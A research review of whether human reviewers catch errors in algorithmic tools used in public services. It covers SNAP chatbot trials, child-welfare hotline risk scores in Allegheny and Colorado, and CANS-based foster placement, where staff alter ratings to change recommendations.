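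That warning had little effect. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and they didn't follow either very much. When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation, but the professionals earned no more than the people who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a common name for under-reliance, rather than automation bias.

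The biased tool still changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. Even a tool that people mostly ignore can shift an office's decisions as a whole if it pushes everyone in the same direction, while each reviewer overrides it often and feels independent. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are correcting a biased tool, because they may be overriding it on the wrong cases.

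The study's evidence on selective adherence is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. But their figures show that personal preferences influenced choices about equally in all three groups, so the AI neither reduced nor increased that influence.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A benefit office that only writes "use your judgement" in its manual hasn't told staff when to override or given them a reason to disagree with management.

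### Cadets and wrong advice

Recent experiments with officials who decide claims or screen reports are hard to find, and the nearest substitute is a study of future army officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a series of aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets answered within seconds, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

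When the AI was wrong on the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested than when they described it as still in training. The public barely reacted to either description. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets, which fits the Dutch result that people are no more likely to follow advice because it is labeled "algorithm".

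Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. That is possible, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent correct in practice rounds compared with 52 percent for the other group. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for everything else that distinguishes the cadets. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

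The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, around 45 percent. This is weak evidence that training does not affect under-reliance, because the number of rounds counted suggests that the figure includes cases where the AI confirmed a person's correct first answer and they had no reason to switch.

### Does a person plus AI beat either alone?

The standard reference on combining people and AI is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was a modest 0.23 standard deviations, concentrated in tasks that involve choosing between options, as a reviewer does. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, and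 to make results worse when the AI was better.

Most of those experiments predate the tools that agencies buy now, but later findings largely fit the pattern. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a summary for general readers, also concludes that people working with AI rarely do better than the AI alone. In the SNAP trial, the best chatbots were right at least 96 percent of the time, while the caseworkers who used them were right 76 percent of the time.

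Agencies tend to confuse the claim that the tool helps staff with the claim that staff protect claimants from the tool's errors. The SNAP trial supports the first claim. For chatbots above about 80 percent accuracy, it points against the second, since caseworkers introduced more errors than they removed. An agency that must by law have a person decide can rely on the first claim. But if it tells a court or a legislature that its reviewers are a safeguard, it is making the second claim and needs evidence about its own reviewers.

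Average accuracy gives wrongful denials and wrongful approvals equal weight, but a reviewer who stops ten wrongful denials and causes fifteen small overpayments may be well worth having. None of these tests let the reviewer phone the claimant, which is how a specialist would learn that Rosa's overtime lasted a week.

### Why the findings conflict

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies of people using AI for decisions or analysis and found widespread contradictions. Some studies found automation bias and others found little or none, even when the tools had the same role and the users were experts. They attribute these contradictions to vague task descriptions, tests without realistic context, and too few participants who would actually use the tool. These explanations are reasonable, but some of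 the disagreement also has more specific causes.

The evidence reviewers can check the advice against probably matters most. The Dutch participants had contradictory evidence right next to the prediction, and the cadets could compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. Neither group fell for bad advice in large numbers, at least by the measures used. The SNAP caseworkers had only their memory of the rules, and wrong suggestions misled them badly. These experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the pattern makes sense. A specialist with Rosa's pay stubs open can see the week of overtime, which the words "income discrepancy: $310" don't reveal.

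In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, reviewers saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used. When they overrode the AI, they could only be weighing those facts differently, and the AI was better at weighing them. Some of the professionals said in interviews that their strength lay in judging a particular person's situation. They may well be right, but the experiment did not test this.

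The difficulty of the cases also affects what a study finds. Wrong advice does the most harm on easy questions, and right advice does the most good on hard ones. A researcher who picks easy cases will therefore find that an AI tool misleads people, while one who picks hard cases will find that the same tool helps them, and both can be right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether people are more likely to over-rely or under-rely. Past a certain point, though, difficulty seems to have no consistent effect. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded users either accept the AI's advice to save effort or stop using it, and that researchers do not yet know why users respond differently.

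Expertise is hard to use as an explanation because the word covers several things. In the SNAP trial, years on the job barely predicted scores, and only 4 percent of caseworkers called themselves very familiar with the material. Someone may help clients fill in forms for four years without learning how to treat a medical deduction. Ziadeh and Knoche find that people who know a subject well rely less on the tool's explanation of a single recommendation, since they can judge from the raw data. Knowledge of the tool is a separate kind of expertise. A specialist who knows that the software averages income over a quarter will suspect the flag on Rosa's claim even without being an expert on overtime.

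Paying professionals for accuracy did not solve the problem in the Joint Research Centre's study, where they gave up earnings by ignoring good advice. The sums were small, about six euros on average for those making hiring decisions. Participants also complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and without feedback an incentive for accuracy is of limited use.

Kahn and colleagues quote an older review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. In the SNAP trial, though, caseworkers agreed with excellent and poor chatbots at about the same rate. Missing feedback may also explain this difference, because the caseworkers had 45 questions and no answer key, which gave them little chance to learn how good their chatbot was. A specialist who sees correct flags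 for six months will learn that the tool is accurate, and may stop checking them. If so, short experiments understate how much staff come to rely on a good tool.

### From the laboratory to the office

Some of these results should carry over. Wrong advice can mislead people who do this kind of work, even on questions they could have answered alone. Staff also ignore advice that would have helped them. Their own impression of a tool's accuracy may be worthless, so a staff survey is a bad way to find out whether review works. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to interviews. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials and found that most combined the algorithm with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. This is useful evidence of how officials see their work, but someone who follows a wrong flag usually believes the flag was right and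 is unlikely to call that deference.

An office should not apply the SNAP trial's percentages to its own reviewers, because its staff, cases, tool and frequency of errors are different. If it cited the trial to claim that "our reviewers catch 20 percent of errors," it would be making the number up. In the trial's weakest condition, 21 of 45 suggestions were wrong. A specialist who sees one wrong flag in fifty has far less reason to stay alert.

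Participants in these experiments could also reject the advice with one click, the same effort as accepting it. In an office, an override may require a written justification, a call to the claimant and a manager's signature, while forty other files wait. This extra work encourages agreement, so reviewers in an office that makes overriding slow probably catch a smaller share of errors than participants did in the laboratory. Accountability could have the opposite effect, because a specialist who will have to defend a denial at a hearing, unlike a survey participant, has a reason to read the pay stubs.

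Experiments that use questions with known answers apply better to Rosa's work than to Maya's. Federal rules settle whether a client can deduct a bus fare, so a researcher can check a caseworker's answer against them. But if a supervisor sends someone to investigate a family with a score of 16 and the investigator finds nothing, that doesn't show the supervisor was wrong, because a sensible decision on the evidence can still turn out badly. To test hotline staff properly, a researcher would have to plant an error in the score or follow many families for years.

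The experiments described here in detail all measured what people do with advice they receive, not what they miss when the tool raises no warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure this. The experiments' figures therefore leave out mistakes like the unread childcare receipt.

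## Evidence from child-abuse hotline screening and intake routing

Researchers can't check hotline decisions against known correct answers, but a few American counties have given them unusually good access to those decisions. Most of the evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and two counties in Colorado. A research centre in Auckland helped build the tools in all three counties, so the findings may not apply to tools designed differently.

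### How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, and the county Department of Human Services (DHS) web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as still in use. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists similar tools in Los Angeles County and in Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado. About two-thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a manual risk-assessment tool, so in much of the country the alternative to a predictive score is a form that staff fill in by hand.

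*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the Allegheny process. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, and the tool plays no part in those decisions. County staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which mainly concern neglect. A teacher's call about a hungry child like Maya would normally be one of these.

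The screener reads the allegation, looks up the family in the county's data warehouse and then runs the tool. The tool uses earlier child-protection reports, court and jail records, records from other county services and the child's birth record. It covers everyone named in the report, including the alleged perpetrator. Race is not an input. For each child, the tool predicts the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, on a scale of 1 to 20.

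If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves closing the report. If the score is low and the children are older, the tool recommends closing the report, but the screener can send an investigator without special approval. In all other cases, including Maya's score of 16, the screener sees the number and no recommendation.

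These rules make low scores easier to override than high ones, because a screener has to persuade a supervisor only when overriding a high score.

Investigators and later caseworkers never see the tool's score, which keeps it from influencing what they find in the home. Screeners don't learn what the investigators found, except in rare cases where a child dies or nearly dies, so a screener could use the tool for years without finding out how often it is right.

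The county has not been consistent about what the score means. The first version predicted both removal from home and another report to the hotline, and displayed whichever score was higher. Allegheny County DHS (2019) described the tool as predicting foster care placement. The current web page refers to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A supervisor reading that could easily mistake a score of 19 for a measure of danger, when it is a forecast of what the agency and a court will do.

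### When the screen showed the wrong score

After the launch, a fault gave some screeners wrong scores. Database queries sometimes returned zero for families that did have a record, so the model worked from an incomplete history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, uses this fault as a natural experiment. The researchers calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those that staff had to investigate, and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

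Screeners used their own judgment when the displayed scores were wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the investigated reports with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated reports. So the screeners had often picked out families that the agency later decided to serve.

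Staff did less well with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. In the top band, they investigated 66 percent of all reports flagged for mandatory investigation and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43 percent of the wrong flags and somewhat fewer than 34 percent of the correct ones. Overriding a correct flag isn't necessarily an error, because a family can be at high risk of a future removal and still not need an immediate investigation.

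This is the best field evidence that hotline staff can resist a faulty score, but it covers only scores that differed from what the model should have produced, regardless of what later happened to the child. The screeners could open the records that the query had missed, so they could easily find the correct information. If a model has all the right data and still gives a family a misleading score, the records will not reveal the error in this way.

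The screeners may also have made up for the errors without noticing them. A screener who never looks at the score but always reads the family's history will tend to investigate families with long histories. These are also the families that should have had high scores, so the screener will seem to be correcting the tool. This explanation fits well with the finding that staff investigated reports that deserved the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

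But staff did not ignore the tool completely. The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after the launch, while the investigation rate for reports that qualified for the mandatory flag rose from 58 to 71 percent. The researchers also point out that these screeners had learned to read case histories before there was a score. Screeners hired in 2026 may never have had to learn to do this without one.

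### Racial disparities with and without the tool

In 2022 Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny staff with those the score alone would have produced. They found that the score alone would have led to a much larger gap between Black and white children than the staff's decisions did. The county objected that the researchers had used the wrong dataset and the wrong exclusions, and supplied new data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the full analysis on the new data, which covered 35,697 children reported after the launch instead of 51,750.

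| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, investigating every child labelled high risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, investigating only mandatory flags | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues report the results in the first three rows, and the last row follows from their counts of children at each risk level. The last row helps check whether the gap depends on the cut-off. Under the rule in the third row, 58 percent of all children would be investigated, far more than staff investigated. The rule in the last row is much stricter but still leaves a larger gap than the staff's decisions. The main finding therefore held after both the county's corrections and a change of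 cut-off.

In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5 percent. After the county corrected its list of which reports to count, the score was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. That seems right, since the correction reversed the result.

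The county's defenders also object to the comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. For a family in Pittsburgh, it matters more whether staff treat Black and white children more equally with the tool than they did without it. But anyone judging human review also needs the theoretical comparison, because it shows what would happen if staff followed the tool's recommendations without reviewing them.

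Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool launched. It narrowed most among the highest-scoring reports, by 6.0 points, which suggests that the default to investigate caused much of the reduction. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

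The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half, though that estimate is less certain. The researchers think the gap narrowed partly because the tool added high-risk white families to the investigations, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that fewer Black families were investigated.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this, and the method is sound, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. The size of the effect also depends on which years are included and whether one counts children or reports. The gap barely changes in the table above, which counts children and starts in 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues' year-by-year estimates show the overall gap dropping sharply at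 the launch and then partly recovering, though the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

The county's fullest reply is Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), a summary of an evaluation it commissioned from researchers at Stanford. It reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 percent and that the gap in removals within six months disappeared. The county's table marks neither result as statistically significant. The period after the launch, from October 2019 to March 2021, also included the first year of the pandemic, when schools closed and many teachers had little contact with the children they would normally report on.

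### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effect from other changes that a before-and-after study would mix in with it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When a family was first reported during the trial, a computer randomly decided whether staff could see the family's risk score. The family stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

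In this county, teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they investigate about 30 percent of them. One member reads out the caller's account, another looks up the scores, and the team then talks until it agrees. As in Allegheny, the score predicts removal within two years and runs from 1 to 20. It does not use the new allegation, and no score triggers an investigation by default. The chance of removal was 14 percent for a child with a score of 15 and 48 percent for a child with a score of 20.

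Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which the child-welfare agency does not control. Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, just meeting the threshold (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. All six improved, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

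Teams with the score investigated different families at each level of risk, but they did not investigate more families overall or choose high-scoring families more often. Investigators found an injury in about 11 percent of the children these teams investigated, compared with 6 percent without the score. Children whose reports the teams closed had somewhat fewer later hospital visits for possible maltreatment. Because the agency had not investigated those families, the difference must mostly reflect better choices about which reports to close.

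The teams' notes suggest an explanation, because they more often mentioned siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports when the score was available. Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams grasp the family's history quickly and give more attention to the new allegation. A score of 16 would give Maya's supervisor a reason to ask why four earlier reports had not solved the problem, and whether the hunger was new. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

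This result suggests that a score can improve decisions even when staff don't do what it seems to recommend. It is weaker evidence that staff correct the tool's mistakes. The trial had no group in which decisions were based on the score alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills simulated one instead, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Teams with the score did slightly better than the simulation, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

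The findings on race need more caution. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the gap nearly vanished with the tool. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had only about two dozen children. Grimon and Mills also corrected a mistake in their statistical code that had made the reduction in health disparities between groups look highly significant. The corrected estimates are not distinguishable from zero. Allegheny County DHS had cited the reduction in hospitalisation disparities from a 2023 draft of the Colorado study as statistically significant support for its own findings.

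### What teams in Douglas County said about the score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed full transcripts, which capture far more of a conversation than meeting notes do. The transcripts covered 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, recorded soon after the county introduced its risk-scoring tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. Only randomly chosen teams could see the score, and they were supposed to look at it after reaching a first view.

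When the score matched the team's own assessment, the teams were pleased and moved on, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned it. Scores in the middle of the range did not help workers choose between investigating and closing. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered care, which might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the workers discussed only the score.

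Workers discussed the tool at greatest length when they disagreed with its score. They usually explained why the score must be wrong rather than reconsidering the case. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to old reports, that the score probably reflected a parent's drinking, or that the tool did not account for the family's current counsellor. Some of these explanations were good. The tool did not use the new allegation, so a low score meant very little for a child with a fresh injury and no history. Other explanations were guesses by workers who had received three hours of training, some of whom admitted that they had not read the materials.

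Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. The first alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and a score of 16 led a worker to insist that the team take its doubts about the child's cuts seriously. The second alleged sexual abuse, and the team was about to close it when a score of 20 prompted them to contact colleagues who already had an open case on the child. These may have been the two most valuable moments in the transcripts. Across all the reports, the score had no detectable relationship to the decision.

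This is selective adherence, though without the ethnic stereotypes of the Dutch experiments. If staff use a score only to confirm their decisions, it can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

The Colorado trial seems to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things. A transcript can show a team changing its mind, but it is less likely to show that the score influenced the discussion towards custody before anyone had formed an opinion. Teams in the trial also saw the score before they deliberated, while those in Douglas County saw it afterwards. Seeing the score last protects the team's independent judgement, but it also means people already have a decision to defend. Neither study tested the order directly, and the Douglas County teams were new to their tool, so this explanation is a guess.

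### Ignoring a score is not the same as checking it

A team that ignores the score avoids automation bias, but it doesn't oversee the tool either, and the usual statistics can make the team look as if it does. A county that investigates 45 of every 100 reports regardless of the score would close, without investigation, 55 percent of the reports with wrongly high scores. That looks like an excellent rate of catching the tool's errors, but the county would also close 55 percent of the reports whose high scores were right.

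Reviewers exercise real oversight when they follow the score where it adds accurate information and depart from it where it doesn't. The Allegheny staff showed a modest ability to do this, overriding wrong mandatory flags at least nine percentage points more often than correct ones. The Douglas County teams showed hardly any.

Staff indifference to a model's scores does protect families if the model is bad, but it would be a mistake for an agency to rely on it, because management can quickly change staff habits. If Maya's county made investigation the default for high scores, staff who had never taken the scores seriously would have no practice in questioning them. In Allegheny, the largest changes came among the highest-scoring reports, which suggests that such a default would have a real effect.

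Other evidence suggests that some staff defer to the algorithm. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, finds that investigations did not increase after counties adopted screening algorithms, while the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. It argues that workers under time pressure defaulted to the algorithm's recommendation and stopped analysing cases properly. But the data do not record what workers did with the scores, so deference is only one possible reason for the fall.

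Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent after 121 counties in eight states adopted risk models for use during investigations. The decline was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that fewer families were wrongly labelled as abusive or that more abuse was missed, and the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

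### Outcomes that nobody observes

That ambiguity affects nearly all research on hotlines, because a county rarely learns what happened to the children whose reports it closed. Suppose a county closes 1,000 reports and 60 of those children later suffer abuse. If neighbours or teachers report 30 of them again, and the agency eventually removes 10 from their homes, a study that counts removals will find only 10 of the 60 mistakes.

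Removal is also a decision by the agency and a court, so a study that judges screening decisions by whether a child was later removed partly tests whether screeners agree with their colleagues. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a report as a false negative if the county closed it and then removed a child within six months. By one of their definitions, a report is a false positive if the county investigated and removed nobody. If an investigator visits Maya's home, learns that the family's food benefits have lapsed, gets them restored, and leaves Maya with her mother, the report counts as a false positive under that definition.

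Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a second definition of a false positive, based on whether the investigator confirmed the allegation. False positives under both definitions fell for Black and white children, as did false negatives. Closed reports followed by a removal fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of reports involving white children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. These results are encouraging, but if the county is too quick to remove Black children, a screener who predicts its removals perfectly will score well on this test and still be unfair.

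The same problem weakens any claim that the score is more accurate than the staff, or less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's target to rating players at a game they aren't playing. Screeners mostly ask whether a child is safe now, while the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. A prediction can also help cause the outcome used to judge it. A high score leads to an investigation, and an investigator already in the home is more likely to find grounds for removal.

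Hospital records are a better measure than the agency's own data because the agency does not create them. In the Colorado trial, new reports to the hotline did not fall significantly even though hospital visits for possible maltreatment did, so researchers who relied on the agency's data might have concluded that the tool had no effect. Grimon and Mills suggest that new reports are a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching the family. But hospital records also miss some neglect, since a child who goes to school hungry for a week rarely ends up in an emergency room.

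An agency therefore cannot work out its reviewers' catch rate from ordinary case records, however many it keeps.

### Scores that choose whom to scrutinise

New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, uses a score to decide which cases people review, whereas in the earlier cases a person reviews the score itself. Its model estimates the chance of severe harm, meaning substantiated physical or sexual abuse, for families already under investigation. The agency sends high-scoring cases to a quality-assurance team, which checks the investigators' work. The news site The Markup reported in 2025 that the model weighs 279 variables, including the mother's age and the family's neighbourhood.

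The model does not remove children or close cases, but the second look it prompts can mean more questions, more calls to doctors and teachers, and a longer investigation. If the quality-assurance team asks for another home visit, the family gets that visit because of its score. If the test for review is whether an output changes what happens to a person, then selecting cases for scrutiny needs its own review.

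This use of a score also makes its errors harder to see. People who examine flagged families more closely will find more problems there, which will make the model look accurate, while problems in unflagged families go unnoticed. The agency could check for this by mixing a random sample of unflagged cases into the ones it sends the team, without marking which were flagged. If the team finds serious mistakes about as often in the unflagged cases as in the flagged ones, the model is not helping much to find them.

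Intake offices for homeless people face a similar choice with fewer places to offer. They route households to help ranging from short-term prevention to long-term housing, and many use a vulnerability score to decide. In 2024, Pokharel, Das and Fowler studied a period when caseworkers assigned these services without a formula. The researchers used machine learning to find simple rules that predicted most of the assignments, and treated the remaining decisions as the caseworkers' discretion.

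Caseworkers mostly used their discretion for households that looked less vulnerable in their records. When caseworkers gave these households more intensive help than the rules predicted, researchers estimated that the households benefited more than randomly chosen ones would have. There was no matching loss when caseworkers gave less intensive help than predicted. The caseworkers seem to have known something useful that the records did not contain.

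The evidence is indirect, since no caseworker was responding to a machine's recommendation, and nobody can observe how a household would have fared with a different service. It is still a reason for caution about formulas, because an office that routes every household strictly by score and lets staff correct only typing errors could lose the exceptions in which staff judgement did the most good.

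## Evidence from the placement of children in foster and residential care

After an investigation, an agency may have to decide whether to remove a child from home, what level of care the child needs, and which home or facility to use. Staff often call all three decisions "placement", but different people make them, and software contributes something different to each.

| Decision | Who usually decides | What software may contribute |
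|---|---|---|
| Whether to remove the child | A caseworker or police officer in an emergency, then a judge | Little directly, though a hotline score may have led to the investigation |
| What level of care the child needs | A caseworker or a team, with a court's approval for some residential placements | A recommended setting, calculated from ratings of the child's needs |
| Which home to use | A caseworker, with a supervisor's signature | A ranked list of homes or a compatibility score |

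The best evidence on reviewing decisions to remove children from home comes from a trial that involved no software. The research organisation Child Trends randomly assigned 1,423 children in two Missouri counties to either a standard investigation or one that included a team meeting about whether the child should leave home. According to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Study: Team Decision Making Associated With Better Child Welfare Outcomes*, children in the meeting group were less likely to be removed in the following year. In emergencies, though, the meeting takes place after the child has been removed.

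### From ratings to a level of care

Most level-of-care software starts from the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) assessment. *The Impact of Placement Change on Sleep in Child Welfare* reports that agencies use CANS widely in all 50 states. A trained worker rates a child on 100 or more items, such as anxiety, anger and running away. For needs, 0 means no evidence of a problem, 1 means staff should keep watch, 2 means they should act, and 3 means they should act immediately or intensively.

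The algorithm is a fixed rule that uses these ratings to recommend a setting. In a simplified, invented version, the rule recommends an ordinary foster home by default. If at least two emotional or behavioural items are rated 2 or 3, it recommends treatment foster care, with specially trained foster parents. If the child also has a 3 for a dangerous behaviour such as fire-setting, it recommends a residential facility.

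Suppose Daniel, the ten-year-old who cannot stay with his mother, is rated 2 for anxiety and 1 for anger. The rule recommends an ordinary foster home. If his caseworker rates his anger as 2 instead, it recommends treatment foster care. The arithmetic is almost never wrong, so anyone checking the recommendation has to check the ratings, and choosing between a 1 ("keep watch") and a 2 ("act") is a matter of judgement.

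Saxena and Guha (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that the designers of CANS meant it to record what a team had concluded about a child and to communicate that to others. The algorithm reverses this order by deriving the conclusion from the ratings.

### When Illinois teams and the algorithm disagreed

In Illinois, teams of professionals from several disciplines chose settings for children. Ka Ho Brian Chor, with McClellan, Weiner and colleagues (2013), compared the teams' choices with the algorithm's for 7,816 placement decisions about 6,096 children over four years. For children under 16, the team and the algorithm chose the same level of care 55.7 percent of the time. They agreed most often on the least and the most restrictive settings. For older teenagers, they disagreed 62.9 percent of the time. Many of the disagreements were by a single level, such as a group home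 instead of a residential treatment centre.

Like any agreement rate, these figures don't show how often the teams deferred to the algorithm. The disagreements don't show that a team had spotted a mistake either, because the recommended facility may have been full.

A later study by the same group used 3,911 placement records to track how children fared. Children placed where the algorithm recommended improved consistently, whatever the type of setting. Those whom the teams placed in a less restrictive setting than recommended started with milder problems but improved less. Those placed in a more restrictive setting than recommended started with more severe problems and improved less consistently than children placed as recommended.

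These outcomes suggest that the teams should have followed the algorithm, but they may partly reflect differences between the children, who were not assigned at random. A child with milder problems has less room to improve. The starting differences also make the teams' decisions look better than the outcomes do, because the teams departed from the algorithm in the direction that the severity of the child's problems would suggest. The studies measured improvement with later ratings on CANS, the same instrument used for the recommendation. One of the researchers, John Lyons, created CANS.

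Newer tools replace the fixed rule with a statistical model. MedPath's *Predict the Best Level of Care Placement* describes a registered trial that gives clinical teams an estimate of how likely a young person is to do well in each type of placement. Its main hypothesis is that children whose teams see the estimates will have better outcomes three months later. Such a result would be useful, but it would not show whether teams followed every estimate or rejected the bad ones. To find out, researchers would need a test like the SNAP chatbot trial, with some estimates known to be wrong. Published experiments of that kind with placement staff are hard to find, so nobody can say how often staff catch wrong estimates in level-of-care decisions.

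In *Exploring Machine Learning to Support Decision-Making for Placement Stabilization and Preservation*, Chor, Luo and colleagues (2025) use prediction earlier, to anticipate which placements will break down so that the agency can help before a child ends up in residential care. This use seems safer because a false alarm mostly leads to an unnecessary offer of support.

### Workers who change the ratings

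Saxena and Guha studied a private agency that provides child-welfare services under contract to the state of Wisconsin. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers then interviewed 20 staff, most of them experienced. The agency's CANS algorithm produces three results: the mental health services a child should get, a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and the rate the state pays the foster parents. Workers complete the assessment within 30 days of a child entering care or moving, and again every six months, using information from the foster parents.

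Four in five interviewees said they had to use the level of care that CANS recommended. But workers often changed the ratings until the algorithm produced the result they wanted, and new staff learned from older colleagues how to do this without raising suspicion.

Some workers had good reasons for changing scores. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to quit work to look after the child full time. CANS covers behaviour over the past 30 days, so it could not account for a predictable crisis. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs", a consultant told the researchers. Workers also raised ratings because the basic payment rate was too low to sustain a good foster home, and another move would have harmed the child.

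Other adjustments had less to do with the child. A supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next one. The payment rule encourages such demands, because if foster parents take a child to therapy and the child gets better, the next assessment lowers their pay. When a residential centre had no opening, staff lowered a child's ratings to justify placing the child in a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child's needs.

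Each of these changes is an override, but the agency's records don't show it as one. Suppose the algorithm makes 100 recommendations and workers disagree with 30. They openly depart from six and change the ratings in the other 24. The log shows 94 percent agreement, so a manager might conclude that the tool is accurate or that staff defer to it too much, even though staff rejected 30 percent of its recommendations. A supervisor who checks the paperwork in those 24 cases will find that the ratings, the recommendation and the placement all match.

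If workers overrode the recommendation openly, they would leave the ratings intact and give a reason that others could challenge. When they change a rating instead, a false statement about the child stays in the file. Saxena and Guha report that inflated ratings sent children to services they didn't need. A therapist who later reads the file may wrongly believe, for example, that the child has dangerous outbursts, and a future model trained on such files would learn from needs that workers invented to get more money for a foster home.

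These workers knew enough to disagree with the algorithm but lacked the authority to overrule it, so they adjusted the ratings they entered. Their agency had trained and certified them to rate children, but not to handle conflicts between the rating and what they thought the child needed. The study doesn't establish how common the practice is, since it covers one agency and relies on what staff said and did in front of a researcher. But any agency that ties ratings to money and makes the result hard to override should expect some of it. If Illinois workers did the same, the figures there overstate how often they agreed with the algorithm.

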